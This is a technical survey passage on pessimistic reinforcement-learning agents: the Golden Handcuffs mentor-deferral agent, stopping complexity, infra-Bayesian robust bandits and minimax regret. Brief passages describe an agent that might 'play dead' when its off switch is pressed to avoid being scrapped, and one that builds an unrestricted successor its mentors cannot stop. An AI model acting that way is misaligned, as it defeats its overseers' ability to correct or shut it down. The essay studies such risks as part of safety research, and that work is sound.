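Suppose the mixture gives a probability of 0.1 to a negative reward at the next step. If the reward isn't negative, the models that predicted a negative one lose weight to the others, including the true model. The true model's weight can grow by a factor of at most $1/w_\mu$, so the probabilities that the mixture gives to a negative reward one step ahead add up to at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ in expectation, or about 14 in the example. For predictions $s$ steps ahead, the limit is $s$ times as high. The agent's value can fall to −1 only if the average predicted probability of a negative reward,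 weighted by the discount, is at least $1/L$. Adding up the limits with the discount weights gives the formula for the bound.

This argument depends on looking only a short way ahead. Under a prior over all programs, confidence that no future reward will be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. But confidence about the near future usually grows much sooner, and that is mostly what a discounting agent needs.

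The value check therefore brings in a mentor only finitely many times, with probability 1. The random turns continue forever, but the share of the agent's time they take up tends to zero.

### Which moments count as new

For the safety theorem, the agent uses AIXI's mixture over all computable environments. The theorem also needs a measure of how novel a moment is. No history ever repeats, so checking whether the exact history is new would not help. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore use *stopping complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at exactly that moment.

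*Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains the idea with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take the $N$th exit" needs about $\log N$ bits, while "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays short however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver can't know which exit that is when passing it. Similarly, a stopping program may use only what has happened so far.

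The first time anyone presses a red button therefore has low stopping complexity, even if it happens at step 837,461. An ordinary moment a few steps earlier may have no shorter description than its step number. The thousandth press is less novel than the first, because the program that stops there must include the number 1,000.

Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) introduced the notion in *Universal probability-free prediction* and called it "time complexity". They represented a law of nature as a computable list of the observation sequences it forbids. An observer would see the law fail when their observations matched a sequence on the list.

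A related quantity is the *stopping probability* $M_{\text{stop}}$, the probability that a program made of random bits halts at exactly this moment. It is high when a short program halts at this moment. A program can halt only once, so the stopping probabilities of all the moments in one history add up to at most 1. A history can therefore contain at most 1,000 moments with a stopping probability of 0.001 or higher, so highly novel moments are rare however long the agent lives.

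### No simple event before a mentor causes it

By the safety theorem, there is a constant $C$ such that a mentor acts whenever $M_{\text{stop}}\ge C/(L+1)$, and the agent never takes an action by itself if $M_{\text{stop}}$ would reach that level just after the action.

To prove this, take any program that has predicted the history correctly so far and any stopping program that halts now. The mixture also contains a combination of the two. The combined program copies the predictions until the stopping program halts, and then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. Combining them takes a fixed number $c$ of extra bits. The posterior probability that all rewards will be $-L$ from now on is therefore at least $2^{-c}M_{\text{stop}}$. If this probability is $q$, the agent's value is at most

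$$1-(L+1)\,q,$$

which is −1 or lower as soon as $q\ge 2/(L+1)$.

The consequence for events is easier to apply. Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that can tell whether an event $E$ has just happened. Then there is a constant $C$, which needn't be the same as before, such that if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the agent never causes $E$ by its own choice until a mentor has caused it. A larger $L$ also protects against early repetitions. If $L$ is 1,024 times the required value, the agent can't cause any of the first 37 occurrences itself.

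The theorem also gives some protection when the environment causes the event. If a simple event appears in an observation and $L$ is large enough, a mentor chooses the next action. The mentor can then take precautions or shut the agent down.

This guarantee is stronger than the one for the 2020 agent in two ways. It holds on every history, whereas the earlier guarantee holds only with high probability. It also doesn't depend on the prior weight of the true environment. The 2020 proof relies only on a threatening version of the true environment, which may drop out of the agent's set. Here the mixture contains a threatening version of every model, and the threat keeps its share of the total belief whichever models gain weight. The proof doesn't require the true environment to be in the mixture, though the capability theorem does.

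If the mentors have short programs, "taking an action that no mentor would take" is a simple event, and a large enough $L$ ensures that the agent never takes such an action. A human mentor is hardly a short program, so the result is more useful for mentors that are simple AI policies.

### The price of a large penalty

The value $L=1{,}000$ used so far gives almost no protection, because it covers only events for which $K(E)+C$ is at most nine bits. With $L=2^{30}$ the limit is 30 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary text, and the constant $C$ uses up part of it. A program that recognises a serious catastrophe from raw observations would probably be much longer.

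A larger $L$ also weakens the other guarantees. At $L=2^{30}$, with the same discount and prior weight, the bound on safety deferrals rises to about $1.5\times10^{11}$ steps, or about 4,700 years at one decision per second. Each additional bit in an event's description doubles both the required $L$ and the bound.

The bound is only an upper limit, so the agent might manage with far fewer deferrals. But the safety theorem itself forces some of them. Consider the event "the agent has just acted", which happens at every step and for the $n$th time at step $n$. By the general form of the theorem, a mentor must take every action until

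$$n\,\log_2^2(n+1) > L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}.$$

If $K(E)+C$ were ten bits for this event, mentors would have to take about the first 6,500 actions at $L=2^{30}$. The true constant depends on the universal computer used to define the prior and could be larger or smaller. For a fixed constant, the number of forced deferrals grows almost in proportion to $L$, so the design has some built-in conflict between safety and independence.

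### Compared with the 2020 agent

| | 2020 agent | Golden Handcuffs agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of caution | Lowest value in a set of models that covers a share $\beta$ of belief | Possible reward of $-L$ in the prior |
| Mentors | One, whose policy must be in the agent's class of mentor-models | One or more, which the agent doesn't need to model |
| When a mentor acts | When the mentor looks much better in a sampled model, or the pessimistic value is 0 | When the mixture value is −1 or lower, and at random on a fixed schedule |
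| Performance | Matches the mentor in the limit, with no rate | Nearly matches the best mentor at all but about $T^{2/3}$ steps |
| Safety | Probability at least $1-(1-\beta)/w(\mu_E)$ | Certain if $L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$ |

The new agent is also simpler to define, since it needs only one mixture, one threshold and a timetable. But the timetable makes it keep handing control to its mentors even when it has nothing left to learn from them.

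The rate is the clearest advance. Cohen and Hutter wrote in 2020 that they wanted finite bounds, but the only ones they knew of for general environments were on how well an agent predicts the results of its own behaviour. Measuring performance against mentors makes a bound possible despite traps, because the agent doesn't have to match a policy chosen with knowledge of where the traps are.

Researchers have also proved rates for agents with mentors in narrower settings. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies MDPs with infinitely many states and mistakes that the agent can't undo. It gives an algorithm whose regret and number of requests for help both grow sublinearly with time. The agent transfers what it learns between similar states, an ability the Golden Handcuffs theorems don't require.

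### From the ideal agent to a real one

Nobody can run the agent as defined, because its mixture is not computable. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the algorithm would still be very slow if the models were limited to fast programs, as in the 2020 paper. They are more hopeful about neural networks. Some recent work suggests that neural networks may succeed because they approximate this kind of universal prediction.

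*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines the value check over a fixed number of steps when a learned predictor replaces the ideal one. Let $b$ be a limit on how much the learned and ideal probabilities of any outcome can differ under any policy the agent considers. The values calculated for a policy using the two predictors can then differ by as much as $(L+1)b$. The approximate agent can raise its threshold from −1 to $-1+(L+1)b$ so that it defers whenever the ideal agent would.

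This safety margin quickly becomes too large to be useful. Values never exceed 1, so the agent defers at every step if $b$ is $2/(L+1)$ or more. The probabilities must therefore be accurate to within about 0.002 at $L=1{,}000$, and to within about two parts in a billion at $L=2^{30}$. Suwandi also shows that a low average error in training guarantees little after histories that were rare in training, which is where an agent that relies on recognising novelty most needs accurate predictions. If training reached a history with probability $p$, the guarantee allows the standard training loss there to be up to $1/p$ times the overall limit.

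An approximate agent can defer at exactly the same times as the ideal agent and still perform much worse. In Suwandi's counterexample, action 0 gives a reward of 1 and action 1 gives 0 in one environment, and the rewards are swapped in the other. The two environments are equally probable, so the actions tie, and the ideal agent breaks the tie by taking action 0. A tiny prediction error makes the approximate agent prefer action 1. Neither agent defers, but in the first environment the ideal agent always succeeds and the approximate one always fails. The ideal agent succeeds there only because of how it breaks ties, and it would fail in the other environment. Suwandi adds that the example doesn't contradict the Golden Handcuffs theorems under their own assumptions, but it does show that a practical version also needs a guarantee for the actions between deferrals.

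Other limits would remain even with unlimited computing power. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike. A large $L$ prevents the agent from ever achieving an outcome that a short program can recognise if that outcome requires superhuman performance that no mentor can achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided that someone can verify that they are safe. The mentors must also stay safe when they take over after other policies have acted, and it is unclear how feasible that is.

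The agent also plans as if no mentor would ever interrupt it. Ebtekar and Cohen compare it to an agent that plans as if its off switch did nothing. Such an agent has no reason to protect the switch, but it might "play dead" when someone presses the switch, if it expects that people would otherwise scrap it. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust because its trigger is internal, so a mentor can take over when something unexpected goes wrong.

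They are less confident about successors. The agent might build another agent without the handcuffs, and a mentor who takes control of the original may be unable to stop the new one. If a short program can recognise the act of building a successor, a large enough $L$ prevents the agent from being the first to do it. But a successor could take many forms, and a program that recognises all of them might be long.

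## The infra-Bayesian answer: converge to the best guaranteed value

The performance guarantees so far all assume that the agent's model class contains the true environment. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes as Diffractor), drops this assumption. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution to the problems that Bayesian agents face when none of their models is true. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of environments, and it is true if the set contains the real environment. The agent plans for the worst environment in each set. The goal is for the agent to earn at least as much as the true hypothesis guarantees.

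### Why the truth may be missing

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that an agent in the physical world can't model it exactly, because the world is computationally far more complex than the agent. Other learners can also be hard to model correctly. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, imagine Alice and Bob playing a known game, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against every member of the class may lie outside it. If both players use such strategies, neither has a correct model of the other.

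An agent that does well throughout its model class may fail badly outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example, simplified here and with rewards chosen for illustration. The agent gets 0.9 for every good observation and 0 for every bad one. It gets another 0.1 whenever it takes action 1. In each of its models, the chance of a good observation is the same at every step, whatever the agent does. Its policy is to take action 0 while the observations alternate between good and bad, starting with good, and to switch permanently to action 1 when the pattern breaks.

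In any of the agent's models, the alternating pattern soon breaks, so the policy wastes fewer than three steps on average. If the real observations alternate forever, the agent takes the inferior action forever. A person would notice the pattern at once, but low regret within the class does not require the agent to notice it.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one regularity and leave everything else unspecified. In the simplest setting, the *robust bandit*, a hypothesis gives each lever a *credal set*, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. At every pull, an imagined adversary picks a distribution from the lever's set, and its choice can change between pulls and depend on the whole history. The adversary represents whatever the agent cannot model, which need not be hostile.

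*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2025, first released in 2024) applies this to traffic lights. The residents of a suburb make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but they choose between the beach and the cinema for unpredictable reasons, including the light settings. A hypothesis specifies the average number of trips but not how they split between the two destinations. The agent can learn this average from experience without modelling how people choose.

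Suppose each light has a 60-second cycle. If it is red for $x$ seconds, the average wait per driver is $x^2/120$ seconds. With 30 seconds of red on both roads, drivers wait 7.5 seconds on average wherever they go. With 20 seconds of red on the beach road and 40 on the cinema road, the average wait is 3.3 seconds if everyone goes to the beach but 13.3 if everyone goes to the cinema. Equal settings therefore give the leisure drivers the better guarantee.

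### The worst case within, the average across

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) showed that the rule of preparing for the worst distribution in a set follows from axioms about preferences. The usual motivation is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies that it is less likely.

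Maximin fits both choices. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on black has no guaranteed chance of winning. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, while "red or yellow" is guaranteed only a 1/3 chance. One of the axioms, *uncertainty aversion*, requires that mixing two equally good options never makes the agent worse off. For example, choosing between black and yellow by coin toss wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, although neither bet alone has a guaranteed chance of winning.

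An infra-Bayesian agent usually has several hypotheses. It gives each hypothesis $H$ a prior weight $w_H$ and picks the policy

$$\arg\max_\pi\sum_H w_H\,\min_{\nu\in H}V_\nu^\pi .$$

The agent takes the minimum inside each hypothesis and the average across them. If every hypothesis contains one environment, the minimum has no effect and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If a single hypothesis contains every environment, the agent is a pure pessimist. The combined rule still has Gilboa and Schmeidler's form, because it amounts to taking the minimum over all mixtures that draw one environment from each hypothesis $H$ and weight it by $w_H$.

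In the two-lever class, lever A gives 0.5, and lever B gives 0.4 in model 1 and 0.9 in model 2. If the agent treats the models as two hypotheses, it behaves like the earlier Bayesian and tries B if model 2 has enough weight. If it puts both models into one hypothesis, it always pulls A, because that has a guaranteed value of 0.5, while trying B once and then keeping the better lever has a guaranteed value of 0.49 at $\gamma=0.9$. Changing the prior can't change this choice, because the models inside a hypothesis have no weights.

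### A different benchmark

The theory measures regret against the best guarantee. Write $G_H(\pi)$ for the lowest value of policy $\pi$ in any environment of $H$. The *infra-Bayesian regret* of $\pi$ under $H$ is

$$\rho_H(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}G_H(\pi')-G_H(\pi).$$

For the two levers, the benchmark depends on how the agent groups its models.

| Hypotheses | Highest guarantee if model 2 is true | Does always pulling A reach it? |
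|---|---|---|
| {model 1} and {model 2} | 0.9 | No |
| {model 1, model 2} | 0.5 | Yes |
| {model 1, model 2} and {model 2} | 0.9 | No |

In the middle row, an agent that always pulls A has zero regret even when B would have given it 0.9. "Converges to the best policy" here means converging to the best *guaranteed* value. The earlier standards measure the agent's value gap in the true environment, which can stay at 0.4 forever.

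The last row shows how a class of hypotheses can set a higher standard for the agent. When model 2 is true, both hypotheses are true, and the agent needs low regret under each. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis gets, on average, at least about as much reward as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. The agent therefore benefits from a benign world if one of its hypotheses captures how that world is benign.

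Even then, the agent may earn less reward than it could. Suppose the best true hypothesis guarantees an average of 0.7 from lever B, and B in fact always gives 0.8. The agent could pull A on a third of its steps and still average 0.7, so it would have no regret under the theory's definition.

Kosoy accepts the weaker standard in exchange for weaker assumptions. In the traffic example, the best setting in hindsight isn't even well defined, because nobody knows how drivers would have responded to other settings. Stricter benchmarks can also be unattainable. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier result for MDPs with an adversary, in which regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length. Their benchmark avoids this result.

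### What learnable means

A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor $\gamma$, whose regret goes to zero under every hypothesis as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This resembles Hutter's lifespan version of self-optimising. The two-lever class is learnable even when each model is a separate hypothesis, because trying B first loses $0.1(1-\gamma)$ of value in model 1, which goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. However, no policy is self-optimising for this class at $\gamma=0.9$.

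Hutter's argument that a Bayesian succeeds wherever anyone can also carries over. It relied on averages, and the infra-Bayesian rule still averages across hypotheses. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy the rule picks and $\tilde\pi$ any rival. Then

$$w_H\,\rho_H(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_J w_J\,\rho_J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_J w_J\,\rho_J(\tilde\pi).$$

The second inequality holds because maximising the average guarantee is the same as minimising average regret. If the rivals learn the class, the right-hand side goes to zero, and so does the regret of $\pi^*$ under every hypothesis with positive weight. The proof still works with a minimum inside each hypothesis because it does not require splitting that minimum up.

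*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* also shows that every class of robust bandits with finitely many levers is learnable. The agent mostly pulls the lever with the highest average reward so far and tests the others less and less often. If the true hypothesis guarantees 0.7 from some lever, the adversary can't hold that lever's long-run average below 0.7. It can make the agent favour another lever only by making the other lever's average reward at least as high.

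The essay reports a broader result by Kosoy that a class of environments with finitely many hidden states is learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does. Heaven and hell remain unlearnable as two separate hypotheses. Putting both environments into one hypothesis lowers the benchmark to 1/2. An agent that tosses a fair coin reaches this benchmark, so it has zero regret even though it has a 50 per cent chance of going to hell.

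### How fast an agent can learn

For rates, the theory uses undiscounted reward over $T$ rounds. Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable in this setting if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than $T^p$ for some $p < 1$.

Kosoy proved the first such bound for a robust version of linear bandits, in which there may be infinitely many levers. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. In the traffic example, one equation fixes the sum of beach and cinema trips. Equations are much easier to learn than inequalities such as "the average reward is at least 0.7", which often give poor bounds when the class of levers is large.

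The bounds below leave out logarithmic factors. For linear bandits, $Z$ is the dimension of the hypothesis space and $W$ is the number of equations. For MDPs, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps per episode and $T$ the number of episodes.

| Setting | Result | Regret grows like |
|---|---|---|
| Robust linear bandits | Kosoy | $Z^2\sqrt{WT}$ |
| Robust linear bandits | Appel and Kosoy | $Z\sqrt{WT}$ |
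| Robust episodic MDPs | Appel and Kosoy | $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ |

Both linear bounds contain another factor, which grows when the equations barely touch the set of possible outcomes. For example, the possible outcomes might form a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis might restrict them to a line. If the line touches the disc's edge at one point, moving it inwards by 0.0001 turns that point into a segment about 0.028 long. A tiny error in the agent's estimate can then change the worst case by a much larger amount.

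The MDP result improves on an earlier bound that grows like $T^{2/3}$, but only once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, ignoring constants and with both bounds adjusted to the same reward scale. With ten states and four actions, that is 40 million episodes. The algorithm is also too slow to run on all but small problems.

Kosoy and Pathak found the first fast algorithm for a robust linear bandit. It runs in polynomial time, and its regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt T$, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. It requires the set of levers and the set of outcomes to each be a ball. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so fast algorithms for them probably don't exist.

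A simpler algorithm in the same paper shows how such an agent learns. Given a million rounds, the agent divides them into 100 blocks of 10,000 and pulls one lever throughout each block. Averaging the outcomes within a block removes most of the noise. The agent keeps a region of average outcomes it has reason to think possible, and enlarges the region when a block's average falls outside it. For each block, it picks the lever with the best worst case in this region. If the region contains no possible outcome for some lever, the agent tries that lever first.

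Since the region starts too small, the worst case inside it looks better than the true worst case. The agent is therefore pessimistic about what the adversary will do but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It may never learn about outcomes the adversary could produce but never does, and it doesn't need to, since these outcomes never reduce its reward.

These algorithms don't use a prior to average over hypotheses. In the post *linear infra bayesian bandits*, Kosoy explains that this is why the 2024 work has "imprecise" rather than "infra-Bayesian" in its title, as its bound holds for every hypothesis in the class. The results show that agents can learn partial descriptions at reasonable rates, but they don't give a rate for the prior-weighted rule.

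### Worlds that are kinder than the hypotheses

Partial hypotheses fix the earlier failure only if one of them captures enough of the real pattern. If the agent's hypotheses only limit the chance of a good observation at each step, the agent may still take action 0 whenever the observations alternate. To exploit this, the adversary would have to provide a good observation every other step. This would give the agent 0.45 in reward per step, while the adversary would gain only 0.1. The adversary would never do this, so the flaw adds almost no regret.

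The flaw can cause lasting regret if the agent has a better hypothesis. Suppose an observation is bad exactly when the step number is square-free, meaning that no square above 1 divides it. About 61 per cent of numbers are square-free. An agent with finitely many states can't model this sequence exactly, but one of its hypotheses may be that every step divisible by 4 or 9 brings a good observation, while any other step can bring either kind. That allows bad observations on about 67 per cent of steps. If the agent takes the wrong action whenever it sees the square-free pattern, the adversary gives up about 0.05 per step by producing that pattern and gains 0.1. The agent would then have lasting regret, so an agent that learns this hypothesis can't have the flaw.

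*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates the remaining problem using the example of an agent that has learned only that hot stoves burn and expects the worst of everything else. If the sun comes out and the agent finds a coin, it is already better off than its hypothesis guarantees, even with a burnt hand, so the low-regret standard doesn't require it to avoid the stove.

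One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses that limit the average harm from everything unrelated to the stove. But a limit over any fixed period fails in a world where good and bad spells keep getting longer. A limit over the agent's whole life would have to depend on the discount factor, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow. The essay concludes that the general guarantees are still weak but better than those of classical theory. That seems right, and the difficulty shifts from finding a true model to finding hypotheses that are both true and informative enough.

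### Missing probability as ignorance

AIXI already uses some models that leave part of the future open. Its model class includes programs that may stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter them all out. Such a program's probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1. The usual interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating it as ignorance instead. The model then represents a credal set, which contains a distribution for every possible way of assigning the missing probability to continuations of the history.

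They evaluate policies with the *Choquet integral*, a form of expected value that still works when probabilities don't add up. For a non-negative utility $u$ and a model $\nu$, it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db .$$

Missing probability counts towards a threshold $b$ only if every continuation would reach $b$. The Choquet integral then equals the lowest expected utility in the credal set. Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to a utility of 1 and 0.3 to a utility of 0, and leaves 0.2 unassigned. The Choquet integral is 0.5, whereas rescaling the known probabilities to add up to 1 would give 0.625.

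If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation brings no further reward, just as death does. The Choquet value then equals AIXI's usual value, so AIXI is in effect already pessimistic about missing probability.

With other rewards, the best policy can depend on the interpretation. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the model stops with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights $1/2, 1/4, 1/8$ and so on. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. Always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3 if stopping means death, and 4/3 if stopping means ignorance, because every later reward is then still at least 1.

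Treating missing probability as ignorance rather than death also has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function and the model from below, it can approximate the Choquet value from below too. This isn't true in general of the value under the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism about it, and they suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be better.

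### Two kinds of pessimism

In an online exchange, Kosoy said that Cohen's pessimism is a way to avoid traps and assumes the true environment is in the model class, while infra-Bayesianism drops that assumption and, to a first approximation, has nothing to do with traps. Cohen agreed that their results were very different but thought their rules for choosing actions were similar. Kosoy replied that there might be a way to merge the two approaches, since both use maximin.

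Cohen and Hutter's agent values an action at its minimum over the models it has not yet ruled out. If both models of the two levers are in its set and its mentor pulls B once for a reward of 0.9, the agent rules out model 1 and its pessimistic value of B rises to 0.9. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may instead allow B's reward to vary freely between 0.4 and 0.9 at every pull. A reward of 0.9 then doesn't rule out 0.4 on the next pull, so B's guaranteed value stays at 0.4 however often the reward is higher. Experience can raise the agent's guarantee only by favouring another hypothesis with a higher guaranteed value.

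Merging the two would therefore require more than a shared formula. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem relies on a threatening copy of the true environment, and their performance theorem relies on the true environment keeping some weight. An agent whose hypotheses describe only part of the world can't rely on either. Kosoy has dealt with traps separately, in work on agents that can delegate to an adviser.

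## When does a pessimistic agent reach the best policy?

A pessimistic agent without a mentor can fail to reach the best policy even in the two-lever example. Lever A gives 0.5 in both models, while lever B gives 0.4 in model 1 and 0.9 in model 2. If the agent considers both models plausible, it pulls A forever, because pulling B even once would lose reward in model 1. If model 2 is true, the agent's value stays 0.4 below the optimum.

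A growing horizon doesn't make the pessimistic agent try B. With weights $1/k^2$, this class has a self-optimising policy and the Bayesian rule finds one, because a trial of B loses less and less value over time. But the pessimistic agent considers only the worst case, in which a trial always loses some value. At step one million, it still won't risk losing 0.0000001 of value for a possible gain of 0.4. The self-optimising theorem therefore has no counterpart for maximin.

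Lowering the parameter $\beta$ in Cohen and Hutter's agent can prevent this failure, because the agent then keeps fewer models. Suppose model 2 has a prior weight of 0.6. With $\beta=0.5$, model 2 alone has more than half of the weight, so the agent ignores model 1 and pulls B. If B gives 0.4, that refutes model 2 and the agent switches to A, so it ends up with the better lever either way. With $\beta=0.95$, it keeps both models and, without a mentor, never tries B. In general, the agent tries B only if the weight of model 2 is above both $\beta$ and 1/2. For the Bayesian agent with $\gamma=0.9$, the threshold for this weight was about 0.024.

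In the unlocking-levers example, pessimism and optimism fail in different environments. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B either gives nothing for the first $k$ pulls and 1 from then on, or never gives anything. If the pessimist keeps the model in which B never gives anything, it pulls A forever, while the optimist keeps pulling B. The table shows the result for each agent at $\gamma=0.9$.

| True environment | Pessimist's reward per step | Pessimist's value gap | Optimist's reward per step | Optimist's value gap |
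|---|---|---|---|---|
| B never pays | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B pays after 3 pulls | 0.5 | 0.229 | 1 | 0 |
| B pays after 10 pulls | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the pessimist is optimal even though A gives half as much reward per step as B. Ten unrewarded steps would reduce the value of unlocking B to 0.35 at this discount, so an agent that knew the true environment would also stay with A.

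### Ignoring evidence and failing to look for it

The statistician Leonard Savage objected to worst-case planning in 1951. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts that he called it "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it can make people act as if they knew nothing, no matter how many relevant experiments they run. Lecture slides from the research centre cemmap also quote him as saying that "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested".

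Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a version of this complaint. A policy maker sees noisy data and then either keeps the status quo or adopts a new policy. Suppose that in some situation where the status quo has its worst outcome, the new policy would do no better. No decision rule can beat the status quo in that situation, so always keeping it, regardless of the data, is a maximin choice, meaning that no rule has a better worst case.

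The two-lever example meets this condition, with lever A as the status quo. Suppose a free test reports which model is true and is right 99 per cent of the time. An agent that follows the test averages 0.499 in model 1 and 0.896 in model 2, while one that ignores it averages 0.5 in both. A maximin agent that has to fix its plan before seeing the result will ignore the test, giving up 0.396 in model 2 to avoid losing 0.001 in model 1.

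Cohen and Hutter's agent does better here because it updates its beliefs before it plans again. If it starts with equal weights and the test supports model 2, that model's weight rises to 0.99. With $\beta=0.95$, the agent then drops model 1 and pulls B. It uses the evidence it gets, but it won't give up any guaranteed reward to get more evidence.

### The shortfall argument

We can now work out how much a pessimist may lose. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of models the agent keeps, and assume that it contains the true environment $\mu$. Suppose some policy $\tilde\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in every model in the set. If $\pi$ is the maximin policy, then

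$$V_\mu^\pi\;\ge\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}V_\nu^\pi\;\ge\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\;\ge\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}V_\nu^*-\varepsilon .$$

The first inequality holds because $\mu$ is in the set, and the next because $\pi$ has the highest minimum of any policy. The last holds because $\tilde\pi$ is nearly optimal in every model. The agent therefore earns at least the *smallest* optimal value among its models, minus $\varepsilon$. This lower bound is close to the true optimum only if no model in the set has a much lower optimum than the true environment.

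In the two-lever class at $\gamma=0.9$, trying lever B once and then keeping the better lever achieves a value within 0.01 of the optimum in both models. The optimal values are 0.5 in model 1 and 0.9 in model 2, so the argument guarantees the pessimist only 0.49, even if model 2 is true. The pessimist gets 0.5, which is very close to this bound.

For a finite class of deterministic environments, we can say exactly where the pessimist ends up. Suppose it follows a deterministic maximin policy until some model is refuted, then plans again with the remaining models. After the last refutation, all the remaining models correctly predict every reward the agent will receive. Its value is therefore the same in all of them, including the true one, and equals the best guarantee

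$$G=\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}V_\nu^\pi .$$

This stays true at later steps. If a better guarantee became available, the agent could have included it in its original plan.

The agent's long-run gap is thus $V_\mu^*-G$. It is zero exactly when a single policy earns at least the true optimum in every remaining model, which is impossible if any of those models has a lower optimum. An optimist's long-run gap in such a class is always zero. The pessimist's guarantee can't exceed the true optimum, but in general it need not equal it.

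The shortfall argument is about the plan made at a given step. In stochastic environments, an agent that solves the maximin problem again at the next step may abandon that plan, as in the earlier betting game. Taking the minimum separately at each planning step prevents this but makes the agent more pessimistic, because a different model can then be the worst at each step.

### Minimising the worst regret

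Savage's alternative was *minimax regret*. A policy's regret in a model is its value gap there, and the rule picks the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases. Minimax regret measures an outcome against the best one achievable in the same model, whereas maximin uses only the outcome's own value.

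If $\tilde\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in every model, its largest regret is at most $\varepsilon$. The minimax-regret policy's largest regret can't exceed that, so this policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the true environment. This holds even if the models have different optimal values, and the bound doesn't depend on prior weights. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about medical treatments, that a rule with a small maximum regret is close to optimal whatever the truth is.

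On the two levers at $\gamma=0.9$, the largest regret is 0.01 for trying B at once and 0.4 for never trying it. A minimax-regret agent therefore explores where a maximin agent does not. It also follows the 99 per cent test, since the largest regret from doing so is 0.004. In common kinds of randomised trial, the minimax-regret rule comes close to choosing the treatment with the best average result.

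An agent that uses minimax regret can also break its own plans. If lever B instead gives 0 in model 1 and 0.51 in model 2, then at $\gamma=0.9$ trying B now has a largest regret of 0.05, and never trying it has a largest regret of 0.01. Waiting $d$ steps before the trial has a regret of $0.05\times0.9^d$ in model 1 and $0.01\times(1-0.9^d)$ in model 2. The larger of these two regrets is smallest at $d=17$, where both are about 0.0083.

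The agent therefore plans to pull A for 17 steps and then try B. One step later it has learned nothing, so it makes the same calculation and again plans to wait 17 steps. If it replans at every step, it never tries B, and its gap in model 2 stays at 0.01. A growing horizon doesn't prevent this delay. With weights $1/k^2$, an agent that has already run for many steps always plans to try B about 50 steps later, although a self-optimising policy exists for this class.

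Randomising can help. A plan that tries B now with probability 1/6, and otherwise never tries it, has the same largest regret, up to rounding. An agent that adopts this plan afresh at each step soon tries B. But minimax regret alone gives no reason to prefer this plan to an equally good one that delays. Montiel Olea and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in their policy problems. When the data leave enough uncertainty, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and they can lead to different actions for the same data. Finding even one such rule can be very hard, since minimax problems are NP-hard in general.

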